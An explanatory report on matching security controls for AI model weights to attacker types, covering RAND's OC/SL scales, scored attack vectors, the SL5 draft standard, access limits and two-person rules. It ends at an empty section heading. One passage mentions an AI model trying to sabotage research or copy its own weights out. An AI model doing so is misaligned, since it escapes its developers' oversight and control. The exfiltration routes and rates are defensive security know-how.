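# Matching Security Controls for AI Model Weights to Different Kinds of Attacker

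## What does stealing model weights take, and how do attackers differ?

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. A developer adjusts them over weeks or months of training on very large amounts of text and other data, then stores them as files. For the most advanced models, called frontier models, these files take up terabytes. Anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model. Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the systems meant to hold them. A control is any technical, physical, personnel or organisational measure that makes exfiltration harder to carry out or easier to detect.

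Some potential attackers already have permission to open the files containing the model weights, others can break into computers from another continent, and a government may be able to demand a copy by law. A control that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. For example, a firewall keeps outsiders off a network but does not stop an employee whose job is to work with the weights.

### Why a stolen copy matters

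Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation whose report on securing weights shaped much of the later debate, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. At that 2024 price, the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Building an equivalent model takes data, computing power and algorithmic know-how, but a thief who has the weights needs only the hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its parts before training begins. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

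The theft also removes the developer's safeguards. A developer that serves a model through its own website can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe weights as the end product of a developer's whole investment, and warn that a thief could strip out the safeguards and pass the model on. The developer cannot recall a copy once others have it. For the same reason, weight security matters only for models whose weights the developer has not published for anyone to download.

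### Where the copies are

A frontier developer keeps copies of its weights in many places. During training, the computers save snapshots at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work, and each snapshot is a usable copy of the model at that stage. Researchers load the weights to test, modify and compress them, and staff may use a model internally before its release. Once the model is on sale, many servers hold copies to answer customers at any hour. RAND notes that this need for constant online availability limits how far a developer can isolate the weights. Some of the servers may be in a data centre that a partner company runs and staffs.

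Each location exposes the weights to different people. The developer's own staff can reach the research copy, and people the developer has never met may be able to reach the partner's copy. An attacker needs only one copy, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate route to theft.

### What a theft involves

Most thefts would take several steps. The attacker gets a first foothold (a password, a compromised laptop, a job), moves from there to a machine that can read the weights, and then gets the data out. RAND calls each route an attack vector. After interviewing 32 experts and searching for real cases, it listed 38 vectors in nine categories. Four categories are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access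 to isolated networks or leaked signals, physical intrusion, tampering through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The vectors range from password guessing to a military takeover of the site. RAND concluded that strong security against one category does not protect an organisation from the rest.

Large files help the defender because large transfers are easier to notice, but they help less if the attacker can move the data slowly. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an attacker could move one terabyte (8 trillion bits) in about 2 hours and 13 minutes, but the traffic might stand out. At one megabit per second, roughly the rate of a modest video call, the same transfer takes about 93 days and is much easier to hide among ordinary traffic.

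### The record of known thefts

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one definite and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irretrievably, citing a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The two findings are compatible if a leak does not count as a theft.

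In a later incident, a criminal reached model weights of some kind, but this was not a confirmed theft of a frontier model. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder reached secrets (stored passwords and keys), datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) gives the company's wording as "incomplete models", which could mean half-trained models or only some of the files. Neither account describes these as frontier models or reports that the intruder copied the weights out.

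A second intrusion followed on October 24. The attacker got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). This is an example of the partner's data centre problem, because the first failure happened at a company other than the one whose data was at stake.

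Fireworks linked the early October breach to a financially motivated group and said its breaches were part of a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Google's incident responders, whom Greig cites, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims. Such thieves can profit from a model without holding its weights, which may be one reason criminals have not stolen more weights.

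Several other incidents are called model theft, although nobody is known to have taken weights. In May 2026 hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). According to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), the US developer Anthropic published some of its own source code by mistake and, separately, has accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract the capabilities of its model Claude. Such extraction usually means collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. RAND includes it among its 38 vectors, but the new model has different weights, and controls on the original files do not prevent this kind of extraction.

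The small number of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell or publish what they took, than against theft by intelligence agencies, which would have good reason to keep it secret.

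### Six attributes of attackers

According to RAND, attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access and infrastructure, among other things. We can group funding, workforce and infrastructure as resources. We also add patience, physical reach and legal reach, because each opens routes that skill and money alone may not. An attacker's profile is its standing on all six attributes: resources, expertise, existing access, patience, physical reach and legal reach.

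- Technical skill is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and hardware. A highly skilled attacker can discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's vendor and defenders do not yet know of.
- Resources are money, staff, computers and tools. The US Department of Defense, for example, allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, by RAND's account.
- Existing access is whatever permissions, keys or passes the attacker holds before the attack begins. A researcher who loads the weights every morning has already completed most of the steps that an outsider would have to plan.
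- Patience is the time an attacker can afford to wait for a result. An attacker content with the 93-day transfer can avoid an alarm that the two-hour transfer would set off.
- Physical reach is the ability to get a person or a device to the machines, the buildings or the staff. A technician at a partner's data centre can plug something into a server that no remote hacker could touch.
- Legal reach is a government's power to compel a company, its staff or its suppliers to hand over, alter or withhold something. A government might order a data centre operator on its soil to surrender the disks that hold a copy.

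These attributes can partly substitute for one another. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give its user full remote control of a device, so a small budget can make up for a lack of skill. An attacker can also buy access with a bribe, and a patient organisation can seek it by having its own candidate apply for a job at the developer. A profile therefore describes an attacker's starting attributes, which can change during the operation.

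### Three example attackers

Attackers can differ widely, as three hypothetical examples show. The first is a junior engineer at an AI developer who works with the weights daily but has little hacking skill. The second is a criminal group of expert hackers who work from abroad, have no access to the developer, and need income within months. The third is a state agency with a large budget and competent but not exceptional hackers. It can wait years, and it can compel companies in its territory to cooperate, including one that hosts some of the developer's servers.

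| Attribute | Junior engineer | Criminal group | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Low | High | Moderate |
| Resources | Low | Moderate | High |
| Existing access | High | None | None at the start |
| Patience | Moderate, while the job lasts | Low | High |
| Physical reach | The developer's offices | None | High within its territory |
| Legal reach | None | None | High within its territory |

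No attacker in the table is strictly stronger than another, which would require being at least equal on all six attributes and ahead on at least one. The engineer has more access than the group or the agency but less skill than either. The group has more skill than the agency but less money and patience.

How the criminal group compares with the agency depends on how good the agency's hackers are. An agency with the best hackers in the world would match or beat the group on every attribute, but it would still start behind the engineer on access. It could try to recruit the engineer, and if it succeeded, the operation would combine a state's money and patience with an employee's permissions.

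Which controls matter depends on these same differences. A software update that closes the criminal group's way in does not change the engineer's permissions. A rule that copying weights takes two people is a serious obstacle for the engineer, but it does little if the agency orders the hosting company to cooperate and its managers tell two people to comply.

### RAND's two scales

RAND reduces these differences to a single scale of operational capacity (OC), with five categories of attacking operation. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 opportunistic professionals, OC3 organised criminals and insiders, OC4 the standard operations of leading state-level institutions, and OC5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each category is defined to include all the capacities of those below it. RAND describes the scale as a deliberate simplification that lets companies and policymakers compare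 threats roughly. As a result, the junior engineer and the criminal group both fall in OC3, although they would attack in entirely different ways.

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the category of attacker it can thwart. A system is at SL3, for example, if its protection is enough to thwart OC3 operations. RAND also proposes controls for each level, based partly on experts' estimates of what each category of attacker could do.

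A developer deciding how to protect its weights therefore needs to know which controls counter which attacker attributes, so that it can stop the engineer, the criminal group and the state agency alike. It also needs to know whether a single security level, such as SL3, can certify protection against attackers who differ in so many ways.

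## How do the main frameworks decide which controls answer which attackers?

The main published frameworks for matching controls to attackers are two RAND reports and a draft standard. The first RAND report (2024) deals with model weights, and the second (2026) with the research ideas behind the models. Both rank attackers from weakest to strongest and list controls for each rank. The draft standard, which the non-profit SL5 Task Force published in March 2026, covers only the strongest attackers and sorts controls by the part of the organisation they protect.

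### RAND's five categories of attacker

The OC and SL scales come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report used in the previous section. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government national security personnel, six were prominent in the security industry, and four were independent AI experts with experience at frontier organisations. Only two specialised in insider threats.

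With the experts' help, the team defined five categories by the size of the operation an attacker can mount.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access |
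| OC3 (insiders) | Not specified | Not specified | Far less than the group above | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

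These categories are thresholds on a continuum, with uneven gaps between them. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. An operation costing $50 million would fall between OC4 and OC5, and a system built to stop OC4 might not stop it.

### Scoring the attack vectors

The team then compiled a list of 38 attack vectors. It kept a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. The last criterion applied to a few advanced methods that some states use.

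Experts then estimated how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores depend on several definitions:

- The target is an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the target had that defence.
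- An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker to steal the weights, even if more steps remain.
- The estimate covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.
- Each score describes the member of the category who is best at that attack.

The team collected initial estimates, showed the experts tentative scores, revised those scores, and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores roughly reflect the centre of opinion and are not calculated averages. The team set aside an expert's claim when known cases directly contradicted it, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

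### The rule that places a control in a level

Nevo and colleagues then placed each control at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the vector that the control blocks.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
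| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

A lone professional hacker (OC2) has a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and using a zero-day, so under the rule, SL2 needs a control against it. The SL2 benchmark, the report's list of concrete measures for that level, includes rewards for outsiders who report flaws. A stronger control, two independent layers of defence, does not appear until SL3, where the score has risen to 4. Each layer should hold even if the other fails completely. The benchmarks raise the number to four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5, because stronger attackers are likely to have more zero-days.

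The bribery vector also covers employees who cooperate for their own reasons, such as a grievance or a cause. Its score rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, and the rule places the matching controls at SL3. The SL3 benchmark introduces an insider threat programme and requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code.

Candidate placement means training someone to win a job at the target organisation. The experts thought this largely beyond criminals but gave a standard state operation a 40 to 60 percent chance of managing it. The rule therefore points to SL4. At that level, the benchmark adds a stricter programme for staff with direct access to the weights, modelled on the US programme for nuclear weapons personnel. Background checks on all employees start at SL3, presumably because they also help against other insiders.

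Applied to all 38 vectors, the rule calls for controls against ten of them at SL1. It adds five vectors at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one at SL5. The last is military takeover of the site, which scores 1 for every category except OC5, where it scores 2. (The report's text says that eight vectors are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table gives nine, including military takeover.)

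The SL5 benchmark is still far more demanding than the SL4 one. Many attacks that are possible for OC4 are much more likely to succeed for OC5. For example, the score for candidate placement rises from 3 to 5, and the score for remote access to networks with no outside connection rises from 2 to 4. The rule depends only on when a score first passes 1, so it doesn't determine how much stronger a control should become after that. The team settled such questions by consulting experts repeatedly, and also considered how controls interact and how many backup layers a system needs. It says the scores informed the benchmarks but did not determine them by a strict formula. Readers can therefore trace why a vector first matters at SL4, but they can't trace why SL5 needs eight layers instead of six.

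### What the scores do not measure

A score of 1 can still mean a substantial risk. Nevo and colleagues point out that the scores apply to a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. Suppose ten groups attack the same company independently, each with a 10 percent chance of success. Each group would score 1, so the rule would not call for a control against any of them, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

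The scores are also of little use for judging how well the controls work, because the experts estimated each route's chance of success against a weakly defended company, one with SL1 protections. The team published no estimates for a company with the SL3 or SL4 controls. Readers can't tell from the table, for example, whether an insider threat programme would reduce the chance of a successful bribe from 70 percent to 10 percent or only to 50 percent. The claim that a benchmark roughly achieves its level therefore rests on the experts' general judgement.

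The experts largely agreed about ordinary computer intrusion and about the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, but disagreed much more about physical intrusion, suppliers, human intelligence and the capabilities of states. They also agreed on most of the controls for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for the top levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL3 benchmark includes honeypots, which are decoys such as fake copies of the weights that set off an alarm when opened, although many experts believed honeypots to be ineffective.

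The estimates also date from mid-2024. The team marked seven vectors whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password guessing, and all five attacks specific to AI.

The scores may understate the danger from states. Nevo and colleagues expect capable states to have methods unknown to outside experts. They also warn against judging an attack by its full price. A flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less. Two states that spend the same amount on an operation could therefore have very different capabilities, depending on what they built beforehand.

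### What RAND says about its single scale

Nevo and colleagues reduce attackers' differences to one scale because developers and policymakers want to require more security as models become more capable, and for that they need an ordered series of attackers. Readers whose likely attackers do not match a category can consult the individual scores and adapt their controls. The team also stresses that the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

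OC3, which combines criminal groups with insiders, is the least natural level on the scale. They share a level because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. The scale ranks other attackers by capability, but it places insiders by the investment needed to stop them. Based on money and hacking skill alone, many insiders would belong in OC1 or OC2.

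Each score describes the most capable member of the category, so the OC3 column combines the abilities of different attackers, and no actual attacker has to have all of them. The score of 4 for zero-days fits a group of expert hackers, such as the criminal group in the previous section. The junior engineer could probably not find a zero-day but does not need one.

The SL3 benchmark deals with this by including every measure needed against at least one kind of OC3 attacker. A developer worried only about criminals would still have to adopt the measures against insiders to meet the benchmark. A later section covers whether combining measures this way is enough to certify protection against every kind of attacker.

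Nevo and colleagues state that SL2 does not cover insiders, though they count them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. The SL2 benchmark lets the full relevant development team access sensitive assets, which can include the weights. A company could therefore meet SL2 and keep out most opportunistic hackers while leaving dozens of employees able to copy the weights. Someone who hears only that the company is at SL2 might not realise this.

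Each category includes the capacities of those below it, so an OC4 operation is assumed to be able to do whatever an OC3 insider can, even if the state behind it has not yet recruited anyone. This is a cautious assumption for a defender, since the state might recruit someone later. But the rule also leaves no place on the scale for an attacker who is strong in one respect and weak in another, unless the authors make an exception, as they did for insiders.

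The scale also fits poorly when an attacker has legal power over the developer. Most of the analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. The team warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder for developers in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. The attack vectors closest to this problem are pressure on the organisation through investors or legal leverage, and access that its own executives approve. Both score 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, but those scores assume a company with SL1 protections and, mostly, a foreign attacker.

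### Applying the same method to research ideas

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same structure to a different asset, algorithmic insights. These are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a more efficient way to train a model. The report cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with enough computers and skilled staff can use a stolen insight to improve several generations of models, though the insight alone does not provide a working model.

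The team consulted 20 experts, ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. It identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level matches one of the five OC categories, whose definitions the team copied unchanged, including the grouping of insiders with criminals. Six of the vectors are specific to insights, mainly because people can pass on an idea by talking or showing something. They include drawing information out of an employee in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. The team also dropped some of the earlier 38 vectors, such as password guessing, and added others, such as seduction.

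The new study went further than the earlier one by asking experts both whether an attacker could use each vector and whether defences could mitigate it. The experts answered yes or no, and the team combined their answers into five-point scores. It then compared the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences, and used the gaps to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This comparison addresses a question that the 2024 scores left open, but it still relies on the opinions of a small group rather than on test results.

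Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even the weakest attackers could feasibly carry out some attacks on insights, such as those using exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees or compromised software packages. These attacks need little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's human and procedural failures. In the 2024 scores for weights, amateurs similarly scored 3 on social engineering and on exposed credentials. Ranking attackers by capacity is of limited use for choosing controls against such vectors, since every defender needs those controls from the first level.

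The right control also depends on what the attacker wants to steal. A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a file of several terabytes, but an employee can memorise a short idea and leave with it. The main principle of the 2026 report is therefore compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know more than their own part. The team did not assign specific controls to each type of insight. A single training method may exist at once as code, as a document and as knowledge in several people's heads, and a control for only one of these would leave the others exposed.

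Insights have their own levels in addition to those for weights, and a developer can choose the two separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Saying that a company "is at level 4" would therefore be incomplete without saying which asset the level applies to.

### The SL5 Standard and its threat model

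RAND's SL5 benchmark is a short list of goals, some of which need technology that did not exist in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft numbered version 0.1, begins to set out detailed requirements for that level. The SL5 Task Force behind it started in March 2025, and its technical side has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate that level of protection within six months of deciding to do so.

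The draft adopts RAND's description of the OC5 attacker, with its 1,000 experts and budget of up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research. The draft argues that, at that stage, a model would be worth more for doing research inside the company than for sales to customers, and rival states would have strong reasons to steal it or to prevent others from having it.

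The draft's protected assets include the most capable models, research and software that could help a rival build similar ones, the data that goes into the models, and their output. It aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all these, so an attacker who sabotages a training run is as much a concern as one who copies the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, but this version has no controls specifically for it.

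The draft divides the security architecture into five streams. In the table below, the third column links the streams to the attacker attributes from the previous section, which the draft does not do. The fourth column gives a problem that the draft raises.

| Stream | What it protects | Main attributes it counters | Unresolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Connections to and between the systems that hold the weights | Technical skill, patience | Whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker |
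| Physical | Buildings, rooms and signals that leak from equipment | Physical reach | Whether US government rules for secret facilities need updating for AI data centres |
| Machine | The processors that run the models | Technical skill, physical reach | Commercial chips lack some of the protections required |
| Personnel | Access by staff | Existing access | Whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help |
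| Supply chain | Components and data from outside | Patience, resources | How to detect malicious training data reliably |

No stream specifically addresses legal reach, such as a government ordering a company to hand over its weights. Measures from several streams might still hinder such an order, but the draft's threat model concentrates on intrusion, sabotage and compromised people or suppliers.

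### Writing the standard as an overlay

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their controls as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue groups numbered controls into families, such as access control (AC), personnel security (PS) and system and information integrity (SI). An organisation usually starts with a baseline, a ready-made selection from the catalogue for systems of a certain sensitivity. An overlay lists additions or changes to the baseline for a particular purpose, so it makes sense only alongside the baseline.

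For example, the draft requires that the AI processors closest to the weights run only authorised code that carries a valid cryptographic signature. It attaches this requirement to SI-7(15), an existing entry in the NIST catalogue. A company that already follows the catalogue can compare the stricter requirement with its current practice and see what remains to be done.

The draft uses this format for three reasons: high-security organisations already use and trust the catalogue, companies that follow it can adopt the overlay easily, and an overlay shows only what is new for SL5. The catalogue has no direct equivalent of the rules for constructing secure facilities, so the draft puts them in a separate section and bases them on US intelligence community standards.

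The format also makes the draft incomplete by design. Version 0.1 covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and changes to chips. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines, and promise a detailed mapping in later versions. Until that mapping exists, a developer could meet every requirement in the draft and still fall short of SL5.

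### What the streams show that the levels hide

Sorting by stream shows weaknesses that an organisation's overall level does not. Two developers could both meet the SL2 benchmark in full, but differ in which SL3 measures they have added. Suppose the first has adopted all those for its network and software but none against insiders, and the second has done the reverse. Both remain at SL2 because each lacks part of SL3, yet the criminal group would have a better chance against the second and the junior engineer against the first.

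RAND's report groups the controls within each security level under headings such as weight security, personnel security and supply chain. Reducing the benchmark to a single number loses this detail.

The obstacles to SL5 also differ between streams. A developer can pay for a stronger building, but it needs chip makers to change their products, and it may need new laws or government contracts to vet its staff thoroughly enough. Thiergart and colleagues note that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers cannot influence a chip's design once it is complete. A company might therefore finish the physical stream while its progress on the machine stream still depends on another organisation.

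RAND's levels give a developer intermediate goals and name the attackers that each should stop. The draft standard sets a single end goal, so a company that has completed half of it cannot tell from the document whether it is now safe from criminals, insiders or an ordinary state operation.

The two approaches also lead to different advice about what to do first. Nevo and colleagues generally recommend putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. However, developers that must move up several levels within a few years may have to start early on the measures that take longest to implement. The SL5 Task Force expects frontier developers to be in that position, and its first draft consists of those measures.

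## How do fewer access rights and two-person rules limit insiders?

A developer can limit the harm that an insider such as the junior engineer could do with their permissions by restricting how many people can access the weights and how much access each has, and by requiring a second person for the most sensitive actions. Both measures work on anyone who holds permissions, regardless of whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders, which is disputed.

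### Fewer people, for less time

Access minimization means reducing how many people and programs can reach the weights, how long they have access, and what they can do with them. It applies an older principle called least privilege. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines least privilege as giving users and software components only the access their duties require.

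RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people may access the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts its output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. No outside service may have access.

The benchmark also bars persistent access. Staff must renew their permissions periodically, and they view sensitive code through a web page instead of keeping a copy on a laptop. In a typical system of this kind, an engineer requests access for a particular task, and the permission expires a few hours later, so nobody has to remember to remove it.

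Suppose an engineer needs the weights for four hours a week. A standing permission can be misused during all 168 hours of the week, but a temporary one only during those four, or about 2 percent of the time. Someone who stole the engineer's password on a Sunday probably couldn't use it to reach the weights. Temporary rights do much less against a dishonest employee with a genuine reason to work with the weights, because the employee can choose when to request access, although each request leaves a record that investigators can check.

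These measures were designed with employees in mind, but they also help against hackers. RAND points out that reducing insider risk also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders or take over their devices. The criminal group gains little by stealing an account that cannot reach the weights. The same limits apply to AI systems that work inside a developer's network, since they too can misuse broad permissions.

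### Using a model without being able to copy it

Most people who use a model never need to see its weights. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, nobody, including the developer's own staff, gets direct read access to any copy of them, because anyone who can read a file can duplicate it. Staff work through interfaces that return results without revealing the weights. RAND's report recommends three designs, which a developer can combine.

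The most restrictive design offers only a few functions, which the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers can send and receive text. Researchers who train a finished model further get two more functions. One accepts an input in the model's internal numerical form and returns the last layer's output. The other accepts gradients for the last layer (numbers that describe how its output should change) and returns the matching gradients for the input.

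Certifying such functions is difficult because some that seem harmless can leak weights. If a function returns a single weight, an engineer can call it repeatedly until it has returned them all. RAND gives a less obvious example, in which a function lets the engineer choose the formula that scores a model's errors in training, called the loss function. The engineer could write a formula whose score reveals the value of a chosen weight.

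The second design lets approved researchers run any code on a secure server, but limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month and a cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. One researcher who used the whole quota each month to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

The real margin is smaller, because a thief could keep only four bits of each weight and still have a decent model, and part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. The report therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size. If that is 100 gigabytes, the lone researcher would need a little over eight years, while fifty accounts working together would need two months.

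An overall cap on the server closes that gap, but it restricts researchers much more. RAND's example cap lets out less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is less than 10 gigabytes a year for everyone together, while a single researcher's monthly quotas would add up to 12 gigabytes. A developer with a model of that size would have to choose between the two example limits. Software enforces these limits at SL3, and SL4 adds hardware limits on outbound data.

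The third design is a room where engineers may run any code and see unlimited output. The computers have no outside connections, and guards make sure that no storage devices enter or leave. This protects the weights because a person can carry out only a little information in memory or on paper. RAND considers this design promising for the most flexible kinds of research, but more expensive and harder to extend to many people.

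### The dispute over the low tens

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some strongly asserted that a developer cannot secure them without cutting that number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The main drawback of these controls is that they hinder research, including some safety research. Many existing workflows fit none of the three designs because they require full access to the weights. RAND's examples are popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. If only twenty people can use such tools, other researchers have to wait for them, switch to slower methods or study a smaller model.

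The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes especially strict limits. It places the weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated systems that run only code the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. It bans interactive coding there, so a researcher who normally types a command, looks at the result and tries another would have to submit each new program for testing first. Other experiments can run outside the enclaves under looser rules, but interpretability work that reads the weights has to stay inside.

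Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "access". A researcher who can only send inputs and read outputs poses a much smaller risk than one who can copy the weights. RAND argues that restrictive interfaces greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity. Following this logic, its SL3 limits allow at most 20 people to make copies, which is close to what the stricter experts wanted, but let many more use the weights in restricted ways.

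That compromise depends on how secure the interfaces are. If an engineer finds a way to extract weights through a certified function, everyone who can call that function could do the same, so the number of people able to take the weights is no longer limited to 20. A developer with untested interfaces therefore has more reason to follow the stricter experts.

### How two people approve one digital action

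Access minimization always leaves someone able to copy the weights, because a developer has to set up new data centres and replace failed disks. Under two-person integrity, no one may perform a sensitive action or be in a sensitive place alone. For digital actions, the rule is also called dual or multi-party authorization. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such rules reduce negligent errors as well as malicious acts.

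One way to enforce the rule is an approval workflow. Suppose an engineer wants to copy the weights to a new data centre.

1. The engineer files a request that states what to copy, where to and why.
2. The system checks that the engineer may make such requests, and forwards this one to people who may approve it. The engineer cannot be one of them.
3. An approver reads the request and confirms it with separate credentials, such as a physical security key.
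4. The system checks that nobody has altered the request since the approver read it.
5. The system performs that one copy and records both names in a log that neither person can edit.

RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights. It also requires two-person approval for changes to sensitive code. Otherwise, a single engineer could rewrite the program that enforces the rule on copying. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the interface code, so that several people have time to see it and object.

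Split keys enforce a two-person rule through mathematics rather than relying on workflow software. The developer encrypts the stored weights, then divides the key so that no single person holds it. In the simplest version, a computer generates a random string A as long as the key K. It then creates a second string, B, by comparing A and K bit by bit and writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. One custodian receives A and the other receives B. Together they can reconstruct K, but either string alone is random and reveals nothing about K.

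If one custodian loses a string, though, the key is gone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method in 1979. To let any two of five custodians recover the key, a computer picks a random slope r and draws the line y = K + rx, so that the key is the point where the line crosses the vertical axis. Each custodian receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line, and so the key. A single point is consistent with every possible key, because a line can run from it to any place on the axis. (Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, but the principle is the same.)

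Thiergart and colleagues accept either method but require at least one of the most highly vetted employees to take part in any operation on the weights. With either method, once the custodians have combined their shares, some machine holds the whole key, and anyone who controls that machine can copy the key. The weights are also decrypted in memory while the model is answering questions, unless the developer uses confidential computing, which is hardware that protects data while a processor works on it.

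### Two people in one room

An employee alone with a server can remove a disk or attach a device without software approval. The SL5 draft therefore applies the two-person rule to physical spaces as well. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present at all times in Red Zones, the areas that hold protected information. If one leaves, the other has to leave too or wait for a replacement.

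Staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. Sensors detect anyone who tries to follow an authorised person through, and each person needs more than one proof of identity. Only the most highly vetted staff may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including outside repair technicians, needs an escort who supervises them continuously and logs what they do.

The second person must be able to recognise a theft. A security guard who watches an engineer type commands may not know whether the commands copy the weights. Two engineers can check each other's work, but they are also more likely to be friends. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for guards and digital systems on every route to the weights, so that even two people working together cannot reach them without further approval.

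### Vetting and monitoring staff

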